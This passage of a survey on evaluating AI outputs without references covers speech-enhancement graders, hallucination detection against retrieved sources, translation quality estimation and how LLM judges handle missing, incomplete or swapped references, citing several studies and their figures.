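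One could also change the listening test. *MUSHRA-1S* (Lechler and Balić, 2025) argues that listeners need a reference to catch fluent errors, and proposes a test in which listeners rate one program at a time next to the clean original and a deliberately poor version. On speech codecs, its results were closer than ordinary quality ratings to those of an established but more laborious test. The experiments compared average scores, so they don't show how many wrong words the listeners caught. Lechler and Balić suggest using such ratings to train graders. The training ratings could then reflect fluent errors, but a grader that receives only the output still couldn't tell that "fifty" should have been "fifteen".

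Real recordings have no clean original, but enhanced speech can still be compared with the noisy input, which is source material in the sense used earlier. *AuraSE* (Shen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports human scores for how well the two agree. This comparison should help a listener detect a changed voice or an invented sentence, but it is least useful where noise covers a word completely, which is also where a generative program has to guess. *AuraSE* still treats hallucination as a central problem for generative enhancement, even for programs that receive a transcript. Some developers now train speech programs directly to raise the scores of graders like NISQA and UTMOS.

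### Detecting gibberish without a reference

*Confidence-based Filtering for Speech Dataset Curation with Generative Speech Enhancement* (2026) describes an enhanced recording that UTMOS scored 4.01 even though it had meaningless sounds where there should have been silence. The paper proposes grading each output by the enhancement program's own confidence in it. This requires no reference, but the user needs access to the program's internal probabilities. Of the reference-free measures in the paper's comparison, this confidence score agreed best with every reference-based measure except word accuracy, which matters most here.

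A more general approach is to ask how probable the output is as language. De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2025), in *Are These Even Words?*, use speech language models, which split a recording into short units of sound and predict each unit from the ones before it. For a recording with units x₁ to x_T, the score is

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

L is log 4, or about 1.39, if the model gives each unit a probability of 1/4, and about 3.00 if it gives each unit 1/20. A higher L means the sounds follow each other in a less likely order, which is a sign of gibberish. The score requires no reference, transcript or human ratings, although the team needed references to test it. Unlike DNSMOS, such a model considers the order of sounds over spans much longer than a syllable.

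They tested these scores on a program that generates speech from silent video of a speaker's lips. Its output sounds good, but it often gets words wrong because many sounds look the same on the lips. For a second test, ten people transcribed 125 recordings from several such programs. The table gives each score's rank correlation with the share of wrong speech sounds or words. DistillMOS and UTMOSv2 are recent graders fitted to human quality ratings. TWIST is a speech language model that started out as a text model. The last row combines a speech recogniser, QuartzNet, with the text model GPT-2.

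| Grader | Noisy recordings | Speech from lip movements | Speech from lip movements, human transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistillMOS | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| UTMOSv2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| TWIST | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| QuartzNet + GPT-2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

DistillMOS tracked errors well when noise caused them, but hardly at all when a generative program did. The two graders fitted to quality ratings also failed to separate complete gibberish from real speech, whereas TWIST and the combinations of a recogniser with GPT-2 separated them best. So the recording contains information that distinguishes the two, and a grader can use it if its training encourages that.

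Switching to Parakeet, a better speech recogniser that copes well with noise, lowered the combination's correlation with human transcripts from 0.64 to 0.51. De Oliveira and colleagues explain that a robust recogniser tends to turn unclear speech into coherent text, so GPT-2 receives a plausible sentence and does not penalise it.

These detectors measure whether speech is plausible, not whether it matches what the speaker said. A garbled word should raise L, but an unusual surname that the program preserved perfectly may raise it too. If someone says "The meeting is on Tuesday" and the program outputs "The meeting is on Thursday", both sentences are about equally probable, and a listener who heard only the output would accept either.

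## Errors that cannot be seen in the output alone

Suppose a speech program produces the same recording of "The meeting is on Thursday" for two speakers, one of whom said Tuesday. A grader that receives only the recording will give both outputs the same grade, so it will be wrong about one of them. A new feature could let BRISQUE, which scores image quality without a reference image, detect a brightness shift, but no feature of the recording can distinguish these two cases.

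### The lowest possible error rate

A chatbot might give ten users the same reply, "The passages do not contain this information." In three cases the passages do contain it, so the reply contradicts its source. A grader that receives only the reply can pass all ten and make three errors, or flag all ten and make seven.

It could also flag replies at random. Let p be the share of replies that are wrong and q the probability that the grader flags a reply. It then misses a wrong reply with probability 1 − q and flags a correct one with probability q, so its expected error rate is

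E = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q

E is linear in q, so it is lowest at one of the two ends, where it equals p if nothing is flagged (q = 0) and 1 − p if everything is flagged (q = 1). The lowest possible error rate is therefore min(p, 1 − p), or 0.3 in the example. Flagging three of the ten at random gives the right number of flags but a higher error rate, E = 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

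A grader achieves an error rate of 0.3 here only by missing every wrong reply. If a missed error is weighted five times as heavily as a false alarm, flagging everything gives a lower total penalty (7 against 15), but that doesn't separate the good replies from the bad ones either. For any q, the grader flags the same share q of the wrong replies as of the correct ones, so its balanced accuracy is (q + 1 − q)/2 = 0.5, which is chance.

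The general form of this limit is the data-processing inequality from information theory. Let W be the situation (here, what the passages contain), X the grader's input and V its verdict. If the verdict depends on the situation only through the input, then

I(W; V) ≤ I(W; X)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In plain words, no computation on an input can produce information about the situation that the input didn't contain. This holds for ten lines of code and for the largest language model.

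Despite the inequality, graders without the source can still be useful, because real outputs are rarely identical and most carry some evidence. Suppose the grader also receives the users' questions. Four of the ten are about prices, and three of those four got wrong replies, while the other six got correct ones. If the grader flags the four replies about prices, it makes one error instead of three. An odd phrase, a suspiciously exact number or the grader's background knowledge can help in the same way. How much a grader loses without the source is therefore an empirical question.

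### RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact

The reply about the second floor comes from *RAGTruth*, a collection that Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built to study errors in text that language models write from supplied material. Six models answered everyday questions using three retrieved passages per question, described restaurants and bars from structured data, and summarised news articles. Two annotators independently marked the faulty words in each of the 17,790 responses. They agreed on 91.8 percent of whole responses and 78.8 percent of marked spans, and 43.1 percent of the responses were judged to contain at least one error.

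RAGTruth's annotators sorted errors into conflicts with the source and "baseless" additions to it, each either evident or subtle. In one example, the passages recommended 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy but gave weeks 24 to 30 as the best time for pictures. The answer gave weeks 20 to 32 as the best time, which is an evident conflict, though most readers of the answer alone would accept it. Even a true statement, such as that a restaurant takes credit cards, counts as baseless if the source doesn't support it. This suits a system that is supposed to use only its sources, but it means that many errors in RAGTruth are errors only in relation to the source.

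*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that 4.4 percent of GPT-4's answers to the everyday questions were faulty, compared with 51.2 percent of Llama-2-7B's. A grader that passed every GPT-4 answer would be wrong only 4.4 percent of the time but would catch none of the faulty answers, giving it a recall of zero.

The labels are also incomplete. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that a second annotation of 408 responses raised the number of marked errors from 86 to 865. A judge tested on the original labels can therefore lose points for flagging real errors that those labels missed.

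LLM-AggreFact is a simpler test, in which the judge only decides whether a document supports a claim. Nobody has to work out which words the judge is objecting to. *MiniCheck* (2024) assembled the benchmark from ten existing datasets, and later versions have eleven. Each item has a document, a claim, and a human label for whether the claim is supported. Most of the claims come from language models.

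### The same judges with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues used both collections to measure how much a judge needs the source. From RAGTruth they took 250 answers with marked errors and 50 without, and asked three language models to quote any faulty text. Each model judged every answer once with the source and once without, under otherwise identical instructions. The score, F1, combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged text that is actually faulty:

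F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Judge | F1 without the source | F1 with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

The strongest judge, Opus, scored 0.217 without the source, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.336 with it. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Without the source, Opus still flagged about three quarters of the faulty text. But the three judges also flagged between 73 and 80 percent of the text in error-free answers, which is close to the random flagging in the derivation above. The second-floor reply, which a judge passed three times, is untypical, because judges without the source more often objected to most of the text.

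Recall is a poor measure of what the source contributes if any overlap between quoted text and a marked error counts as finding the error, because a judge that quotes most of an answer will overlap with its errors whether or not it has recognised them. On a larger sample, Kumar and colleagues found that judges caught 95 percent of errors by this measure without the source and 92 percent with it. When the researchers instead had a small language model decide whether each complaint identified a marked error, the share was 65 percent without the source and 91 percent with it.

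The F1 scores also depend on the procedure. With a second set of verdicts, and with the user's question added to Opus's input, Opus scored 0.343 without the source and Gemini scored 0.553 with it. Gemini still scored higher, but a single F1 score from this collection doesn't mean much by itself.

The result is clearer on LLM-AggreFact. Across 1,100 claims, the three judges had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587 with the claim alone, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with the document. The document helped on all eleven datasets. The claims alone evidently contained only a little evidence, and the most capable judge was hardly better at finding it than the cheapest. Kumar and colleagues point out that three similar scores don't establish a ceiling, since a better judge might score higher without the document.

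When Gemini was given the document, the share of supported claims it wrongly flagged fell from 43 to 15 percent. That is still a lot when few claims are wrong. The 15 percent rate and a balanced accuracy of 0.795 imply a recall of about 0.74. If 40 of 1,000 claims are wrong, Gemini would find about 30 of them and also flag 144 correct ones, so roughly one flag in six would be right. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that if 2 percent of citations are faulty, one flag in six is right for the most precise language model that checks them, and about one in 35 to 39 for the weaker ones.

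### Where the answer does carry evidence

A judge without the source can also look for contradictions within the answer. When Kumar and colleagues added such a check to Gemini, its recall on RAGTruth fell from 0.648 to 0.299, and its false alarms fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer. The answers were mostly self-consistent, so the check removed correct error reports along with false ones.

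If graders miss errors because they lack evidence, giving them the source should help most with errors that only the source can reveal. To test this, the team sorted 49 error categories from four datasets by where the evidence lies, before scoring them. Adding the source lowered recall by 0.10 on average where the evidence was entirely in the output, and raised it by 0.21 where the evidence was entirely outside the output. The rank correlation between the location of the evidence and the gain was 0.646. This result depends partly on translations from English into German and Russian, where the source lowered the share of errors found by 7 to 11 points. Without those two language pairs, the correlation is 0.578, below the team's target of 0.6. The team suspects that the source made the judge focus on meaning, in a language it handles less well, and overlook other errors.

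The results differ on HaluEval, which pairs correct answers to questions with wrong ones. The judge's balanced accuracy, reported earlier as 0.645 with the question and answer, rose to 0.790 when Kumar and colleagues removed the question. That is not far below the 0.852 with the supporting knowledge, so the answers alone must contain a good deal of evidence. One possible reason is that many of HaluEval's wrong answers are synthetic, and Niu and colleagues warn that artificial errors can differ substantially from natural ones. A grader that does well on such a test may have learned to recognize artificial errors and could do much worse on natural ones.

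Surprisingly, the judge did worse when given the question, flagging 54 percent of the correct answers, compared with 20 percent without it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to form its own guess, then treat any other answer as an error. They can't be sure, because the two prompts also differed in wording.

This study as a whole warrants caution. Its authors work for a company, Hosho, and no person checked how complaints were matched to errors. They wrote down numerical predictions before most of the runs, but kept them in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers can't verify their timing. Of the 81 prediction clauses they tested, 32 met the bar they had set and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the quantitative predictions derived from theory failed, including those about how much the source would help on individual items. The comparisons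 with and without the source held up much better. The LLM-AggreFact result seems the most dependable, since it uses public human labels and three different judges, and another team could repeat it cheaply.

### Extra material that misleads the judge

As described earlier, giving the judge a reference summary instead of the news article did not help. Many teams would rather give it both. The table shows the results for all four combinations of article and reference on the same news summaries.

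| Attached to the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the article raised precision from 0.544 to 0.739, but adding a correct reference summary lowered it to 0.579, undoing 82 percent of the gain. By the data-processing inequality, the extra text can't have removed any information, so the judge used what it had less well. Kumar and colleagues think it relied on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the right passage in an article. That explanation is a guess, but the result was nearly the same in three runs, all with one judge and one collection.

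People who label data can introduce a similar mistake. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) argues that labels based on agreement with a reference tend to mark correct elaborations as hallucinations. Removing the extra detail from a set of answers reduced the share of correct answers with a wrong label from 52.9 to 23.2 percent. A grader trained on the original labels could learn to penalise detail.

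Attaching the wrong source can be worse than attaching none. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, the judge raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer without any passages, 7.5 with the right passages, and 20.9 with passages from a different question. Adding ten irrelevant documents to the right source did less damage, lowering recall by only 5 points.

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) studied a subtler problem, where the extra material is mostly correct. They asked which internet standard covered a given topic on a given date. Newer standards often replace older ones, so an answer that cites an older standard is right for a date before the replacement and wrong for a later date. The judge received the question, the answer, and the titles, dates and abstracts of the older standard and its replacement. The researchers deleted any sentence in the abstracts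 that mentioned the replacement, so the judge had to infer it.

The team then added one line from a record of which standards were still in force. With a correct record, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation. To imitate the gaps in real records, the team deleted half of the replacements, so the record listed those old standards as still in force. These gaps affected 24 outdated citations, and the table shows how many of them the judges caught.

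| Judge | Without the record | With the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges had the same two abstracts in both conditions, so this is unused evidence in the sense defined at the start. Changing the line to the true statement that the record listed no replacement didn't help. When warned that the record might be incomplete, the three larger models again caught most of the errors they had missed, but they also went back to wrongly flagging standards that a newer one had updated without replacing.

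The test is small, and the judges' high scores without the record may overstate their ability. Every valid standard the judges wrongly flagged had almost the same title as a newer one, so they may have been treating similar titles as a sign of replacement. Still, Shah and colleagues worked without company funding, and they found a large effect in all four judges and again with a different random set of deletions. If a team adds a database lookup to its judge, the judge could easily miss whatever the database misses.

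### How much of the source is enough

A judge may also fail to use a source because it is long. On HaluEval's document summaries, attaching the document raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. When Kumar and colleagues had the judge restate the document first, balanced accuracy fell to 0.665, even though most restatements were accurate.

Selecting the relevant part of the source worked better, at least on RAGTruth's short passages. When the judge received only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11 percent of the source, its recall was 0.908, compared with 0.927 with the whole source. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer.

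The 98 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge given the rest of the source without those sentences still had a recall of 0.870, or 94 percent of the full figure. Its false alarms, however, nearly tripled. A judge that can't find support for a claim tends to flag it, so it catches most of the errors but also flags many correct claims. The nearest sentences mainly help the judge avoid flagging correct claims.

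The selection can also go wrong if the decisive sentence uses different words from the claim. If an answer describes a medicine as safe for daily use and the leaflet warns against it under the heading "Pregnancy", a program that looks for similar sentences may leave out the warning. Keeping the whole source and numbering its sentences would take less work and probably be safer. When the judge had to cite a sentence for each complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88, and recall fell by only half a point.

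### Entailment checks

A grader can compare an answer with its source using an entailment model instead of a large language model. An entailment model is a smaller network that takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The grader uses the source as the premise and each claim in the answer as a hypothesis.

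Kumar and colleagues first tried this directly on RAGTruth and got a recall of 0.64. The model's median score for whether the source implied a claim was 0.986 for faulty claims, hardly lower than the 0.995 for claims without errors. They then combined the model's outputs into a graph that connected claims with requirements and source sentences, and treated certain patterns of connections as errors. On 390 answers, the graph had a recall of 0.927 and raised 5.6 false alarms per error-free answer, while the LLM judge had a recall of 0.915 and raised 7.5.

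The same graph failed on summaries. On HaluEval it flagged 96 percent of the faulty summaries and 92 percent of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.522. Good summaries rephrase their sources, and the entailment model tends to classify rephrased sentences as unsupported. For example, if an article reports that a firm cut 400 of its 2,000 jobs, a summary might say that a fifth of the staff had to leave. On LLM-AggreFact the graph reached 0.621, well below the 0.750 that Kumar and colleagues quote for MiniCheck, an entailment-style checker trained for this task.

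*MiniCheck* explains why checking a summary against its source is hard. In one interview, an expert accepted weather as an excuse for airline delays but rejected labour problems. A summary claimed that airlines blamed both and that experts disagreed. The expert disagreed only about labour, but to notice the error a checker has to split the claim into its parts and combine several sentences of the interview.

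MiniCheck used GPT-4 to make training data for this. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only in combination. For example, "The bridge closed in 2017" and "It reopened two years later" together support the fact that the bridge reopened in 2019. GPT-4 then wrote one document that contained both sentences and another that left one out, so the second document usually no longer supported the claim. Trained on 14,000 such examples and 21,000 from an existing dataset, a 770-million-parameter model matched GPT-4 on LLM-AggreFact at 1/400 of the cost.

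Checkers can also make the opposite mistake and accept a false claim because it resembles the source. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) notes that entailment checks can fail when an invented statement stays on the source's topic. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) found that the most common error on LLM-AggreFact was being misled by words the claim shares with the source, which affected 5.3 percent of all examples, followed by failing to combine evidence from several places, at 4.6 percent. It also found that most examples in the benchmark test whether a checker can find a statement directly in the document, so a good score is weaker evidence about claims that need several steps. On scientific claims, checkers most often erred by being too cautious, rejecting a claim unless the document explicitly stated every part of it.

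### Mistakes in the labels

An independent study, *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), suggests that checkers with access to the source are somewhat better than these scores imply. It tested 13 such checkers on 1,749 claims, mostly from LLM-AggreFact's datasets. All of them received the source document, so the study doesn't retest how much the document helps.

One team looked for mistakes in the human labels before ranking the checkers. Four language models judged every claim, and the team inspected 344 cases in which a model disagreed with the label and other models found its reasoning sound. The model was wrong in only 68 of these. The label was wrong in 117 (6.7 percent of the whole collection), and the remaining 159 (9.1 percent) were ambiguous. After the corrections, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average F1 over the two labels rose from 76.0 to 86.0, and a larger version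 of MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth.

This procedure probably favours language models a little, because it misses wrong labels that all four models agreed with. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking, but other language models may share their mistakes. Even so, some of the gap between 0.795 and a perfect score on LLM-AggreFact is probably due to wrong labels.

About a fifth of the ambiguous cases depended on facts that weren't in the document. One claim in a football story referred to the "Red Devils", while the article used only the name "United". A language model accepted the claim because it treated both names as the same club, but an annotator who doesn't follow football could reasonably have marked it as unsupported.

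## A grader's own knowledge in place of a reference

The language model that matched the "Red Devils" with "United" used a fact that was in neither the claim nor the article. Learned text graders do this routinely, usually with good results. If a chatbot replies that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a judge can mark the reply wrong without a source or reference answer, because the correct capital appeared many times in its training text.

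A grader's own knowledge doesn't get around the information limit from the last section, since a grader can't work out from general knowledge which day a particular speaker named. But many errors concern things that are the same in every case, such as geography, grammar or the meaning of a German word. A grader can learn those in advance, and its grades then depend on what it learned.

### From counting words to encoding sentences

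Early translation graders had very little knowledge. QuEst, a toolkit that Lucia Specia and colleagues released in 2013, turned each source sentence and its translation into a list of hand-chosen features. The standard ones included the number of words and punctuation marks in each sentence, how common the source words were, how many possible translations they had on average, and how probable each sentence was under a simple language model. A regression model was then trained to predict human judgements from these features.

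Several of these features measure how hard the source is to translate more than how good the translation is. If a translation changes a dose from 5 to 50 milligrams, none of the counts change, and the language model may assign both versions about the same probability.

COMET-QE learns its features instead. Its pretrained language model encodes each sentence as lists of numbers. According to *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022), COMET-QE pools the numbers for the source and the translation into one set of features, and training adjusts the whole network to predict human scores.

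An encoder should ideally give similar numbers to sentences with the same meaning in different languages, but Ito and colleagues point out that not every encoder does. They cite work on one multilingual model, mBERT, whose representations of different languages don't line up well without an extra correction.

Learned features can respond to a clumsy or nonsensical translation that no designer described beforehand, but they are less reliable on small changes with large consequences. COMET-QE detected wrong word order well but wrong numbers poorly. One plausible reason is that "5" and "50" occur in much the same contexts, so an encoder learns similar representations for them.

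Some designers therefore check particular kinds of content separately. KoBE, another grader that Ito and colleagues describe, uses a multilingual database to identify the people, places and things mentioned in the source and in the translation, then compares the two lists. This should catch a wrong name or an obvious omission, but it can't catch a missing "not", because "The minister resigned" and "The minister did not resign" mention the same minister.

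QuestEval, a grader for summaries, covers more kinds of error. It generates questions and answers from each text, the article and the summary, then tests whether the other gives the same answers. If the article says a bridge will cost £4 million and the summary says £40 million, the question "How much will the bridge cost?" gets two different answers, so the score drops. If the summary leaves out the cost, the question gets no answer. An optional model gives more weight to questions that a human-written summary would probably answer, which adds some knowledge of what belongs in a summary. But QuestEval can only find an error if one of its questions is about it.

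Another method translates the output back into the source language and compares the result with the original. This can fail when both translation programs make the same mistake. The German word "Kater" means both a tomcat and a hangover. If one program translates "Kater" as "tomcat" in a sentence about a hangover, and the other translates "tomcat" back into "Kater", the original sentence reappears and the comparison misses the error.

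### A grader that is also a translator

Deutsch and colleagues take the "Kater" example from tests of Prism-src, a grader that consists of a translation model. Its score is the average log-probability the model assigns to the translation's pieces (words or parts of words), given the source. This is much like the score from speech language models described earlier, but without the minus sign, so values closer to 0 are better. A human translation, "But he is not ill, he only has quite a hangover," scored −1.6, while the version that said "he has only one powerful cat" scored −0.4. If the logarithms are natural, the model gave the pieces of the cat version a typical probability of 0.67, compared with 0.20 for the human version. The model evidently assigned a higher probability to the wrong meaning of "Kater", so the correct translation scored worse.

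Deutsch and colleagues argue that something similar applies to every reference-free grader, whether or not it contains a translation model. A translation program has a function θ(x, y) that scores possible translations y of a source x, and it searches for the one with the highest score:

ŷ = argmax over y of θ(x, y)

A reference-free grader M(x, y) takes the same two inputs, so one could replace θ with M and search for the translation that M scores highest. The grader would then be acting as a translator. This wouldn't work with a reference-based grader M(x, y, y*), because the reference y* isn't available during translation.

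If this is right, a team that ranks translators by M is comparing them with the translator implicit in M. No system can beat that translator on M, however good its translations are. Systems that resemble it should score high, and a system that improves on it should lose points wherever their outputs differ.

To test this, Deutsch and colleagues searched for outputs that would score highly. They used data from a 2019 translation competition, with 18 language pairs, and two collections of machine-written news summaries. For COMET-QE, they took a strong translation program's best candidates for each sentence and kept the one COMET-QE scored highest. From German to English, the chosen translations averaged 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best entry in the competition.

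But reference-based graders often scored the outputs of these searches as only average or worse. A clear example is the summaries, which the search built by copying sentences from the article, each time adding the one that raised QuestEval's score the most. These summaries beat every real system on QuestEval, but in one of the two collections they were among the worst on ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs that a summary shares with a human-written one.

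This suggests that QuestEval rewards overlap with the article. A copied sentence answers any question generated from it, in exactly the right words, even if the summary is disjointed. Ito and colleagues say that graders that compare an output with its source are hard to apply to faults such as repetition, wordiness and incoherence.

Human writing also scored poorly. On German to English, only one system in the competition had a lower Prism-src score than the human translations, and nearly all the summarisation systems scored higher than the human summaries on QuestEval. The problem was milder for COMET-QE. Deutsch and colleagues think this is because it was trained on people's ratings of translations, including some by human translators, and so could learn what good human translations look like.

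A final experiment used the highest-scoring output found for each grader as if it were a human reference, and graded every system by its similarity to that output. The resulting scores had average linear correlations of 0.95 with Prism-src, 0.92 with COMET-QE and 0.88 with QuestEval. Scoring a system with one of these graders is therefore roughly the same as comparing it with that grader's highest-scoring output.

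### How much the equivalence argument proves

The equivalence is hard to dispute, but we can infer little from it about how good a grader is. A perfect grader, for example, would be equivalent to a perfect translator. The argument shows that M is limited by its own knowledge, but not how low that limit is.

It also assumes that someone can find the highest-scoring output, which Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge may take too much computation. Recognising a good answer can be much easier than producing one. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 is right. Similarly, a grader could recognise a translation better than any its designers could get it to produce.

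The experiments have weaknesses too. Hiring people to rate the new outputs was too expensive, so Deutsch and colleagues judged quality by similarity to human references, which penalises good text that is worded differently. They also assumed that the human references were better than the machine outputs, calling this "very likely". The high correlations in the last experiment don't prove bias. If a grader were accurate and its favourite output were good, both the grader and a comparison with that output would rank systems sensibly, so their scores would agree.

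An earlier study by Agrawal and colleagues (2021) found no sign that Prism-src ranked a system too high because the system's output was similar to its own. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists, but concede that Agrawal and colleagues didn't find it harming the rankings. In their 2025 survey, Ito and colleagues write that the 2021 study also suggests that a translation model can correctly rank systems that are better than itself on average, but they still call for more research on the question.

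The "Kater" sentence shows how both sides could be right. A translation model can rank 20 systems correctly even if it scores the wrong meaning of one word higher than the right one, since such mistakes may affect all the systems about equally. But a team can't use that model to find the sentences with the wrong meaning.

Deutsch and colleagues still recommend such graders for flagging translations that need a human reviser and for studying how a model behaves, but not for deciding whether the field has made progress. They give the example of a team that measures fluency by the probability a language model assigns to a summary. By that measure, the most fluent possible summariser is the language model itself.

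### Judges on questions they cannot answer

Large language models have far more knowledge than Prism-src's translation model, but they have the same difficulty judging answers without a reference. In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), finance professionals wrote 160 difficult questions with reference answers. They then graded 1,200 chatbot responses to their own questions and to a harder part of MT-Bench, an existing benchmark. Without a correct reference, LLM judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions they could answer correctly themselves. Giving the judges an expert-written reference removed most of this problem.

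*No Free Labels* warns that a judge's overall accuracy can hide poor grading on the questions it can't answer itself. Suppose a judge can answer 90 of 100 questions, and grades responses correctly 95 percent of the time on those and 55 percent of the time on the other ten. Its overall accuracy is 91 percent, even though it does little better than a coin toss on the ten it can't answer.

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) found an even larger gap, but traced much of it to another cause. They had eleven judges both answer questions and grade three weaker models' answers to them. On MMLU Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, the judge Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score of 91 percent when grading answers to questions it had answered correctly and 35 percent on the rest. The other ten judges also graded worse on questions they had got wrong.

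F1 here measures how well a judge identifies correct answers, so it depends on how many of the answers are correct. Questions that a strong judge gets wrong are mostly hard, so the weaker models usually get them wrong too. Consider a judge that knows nothing and approves every answer. Its recall is 1 and its precision is the share p of answers that are correct, which gives

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

If 80 percent of the answers to easy questions and 20 percent of the answers to hard ones are correct, this judge scores 0.89 on the easy questions and 0.33 on the hard ones. This gap is almost the same as Gemini's, but knowledge plays no part in it.

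On MMLU Pro, the real judges did lean towards approval, each marking too many answers as correct by 11 to 22 percentage points. They also made poor use of their own knowledge. Even on questions they had answered correctly themselves, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 graded only around 60 percent of wrong answers correctly. After Lin and colleagues controlled for whether the graded answer was right, the correlation between a judge answering a question correctly and grading it correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 comparisons and never above 0.5.

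These results don't necessarily contradict those of Krumdick and colleagues, because the questions, the judges and the measures all differed. The two sets of results could both be true if a judge must be able to answer a question to grade it well, but doesn't always use that ability when grading. A fluent wrong answer with several steps of reasoning may be enough to mislead it.

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues propose having the judge answer the question first and then use its own answer as the reference. This raised the correlations by about 0.35 on average. It also improved grading on MMLU Pro, but only for judges that could answer more than about half of the questions.

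The method makes a judge apply its knowledge more consistently, including the parts that are wrong. If the judge wrongly treats a contract clause as invalid, it will reject every answer that correctly calls the clause valid. On HaluEval, adding the question made Kumar and colleagues' judge flag more than half of the correct answers, and they suspected that it had done something similar without being prompted to.

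### When the judge and the reference disagree

A judge given an expert's answer doesn't always follow it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. For example, a question might ask which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis, with "nitrogen" as the reference. The judge should then accept "nitrogen" and reject "carbon dioxide", because its task is to decide whether an answer agrees with the supplied reference.

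The table shows how often five of the thirteen judges were right on SciQ, a collection of science questions. In the last column, the reference is a randomly chosen answer of the same general type.

| Judge | Correct reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
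| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half of the answers matched the swapped reference. A judge that graded purely from its own knowledge would score 0 percent, and one that rejected everything would score 50 percent. The judges' most common mistake was to reject answers that matched the swapped reference, which fits GPT-4o's score of almost exactly 50 percent. Llama scored lower, so it must also have accepted some answers that contradicted the reference.

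The judges could do the task when they had no reason to disagree with the reference. When Lee and colleagues repeated the test on another set of questions, using the judges' own wrong answers as the swapped references, the drop in accuracy almost vanished. The drop was also larger when the swapped reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and small for questions about facts that change quickly.

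On SciQ, a more direct prompt reduced GPT-4o's loss from 49 to 34 percentage points. But asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66 points, apparently because it then relied more on its own knowledge.

Lee and colleagues conclude that this is a fundamental limitation that persists in larger models. Their results for two models don't fit that conclusion well. GPT-5 lost only 2 points, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 lost 14, compared with 49 for the ordinary version. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so current judges may well be as robust. Teams that use small or older judges to save money should still be careful.

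A judge is sometimes right to overrule a reference. Seo and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the human labels in their collection were wrong, and a judge that follows a wrong label will mark correct answers wrong. But the judge may overrule a reference without flagging it. If a benchmark deliberately uses fictional facts, or a company has renamed a product since the judge's training ended, the team will assume that the score reflects the reference when it partly reflects what the judge learned in training.

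Judges also make the opposite mistake. In tests by Shah and colleagues, judges given an incomplete record of internet standards followed it and missed outdated citations that they had caught without it. The status of a technical standard is much more obscure than photosynthesis, so judges probably overrule a supplied text mainly on familiar facts and trust it too much on subjects they know little about.

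Specialised fields are a harder test of an LLM judge's knowledge. Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, selects its members partly by examination. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave this exam to three language models in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*. The models did acceptably on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the part that requires writing a legal judgment. An LLM judge's assessments often differed from those of the official committee. One exam with three candidates can't show how common such disagreements are, but few studies can compare an LLM judge with official examiners.

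### Whether a second judge helps

If one judge lacks the necessary knowledge, another may have it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 medical studies and found that panels of several judges were a common extension. In the studies that checked their judges against experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, though it varied widely between tasks. The review also lists the risk that judges can have the same weaknesses as the models they assess, and panels may not remove this risk.

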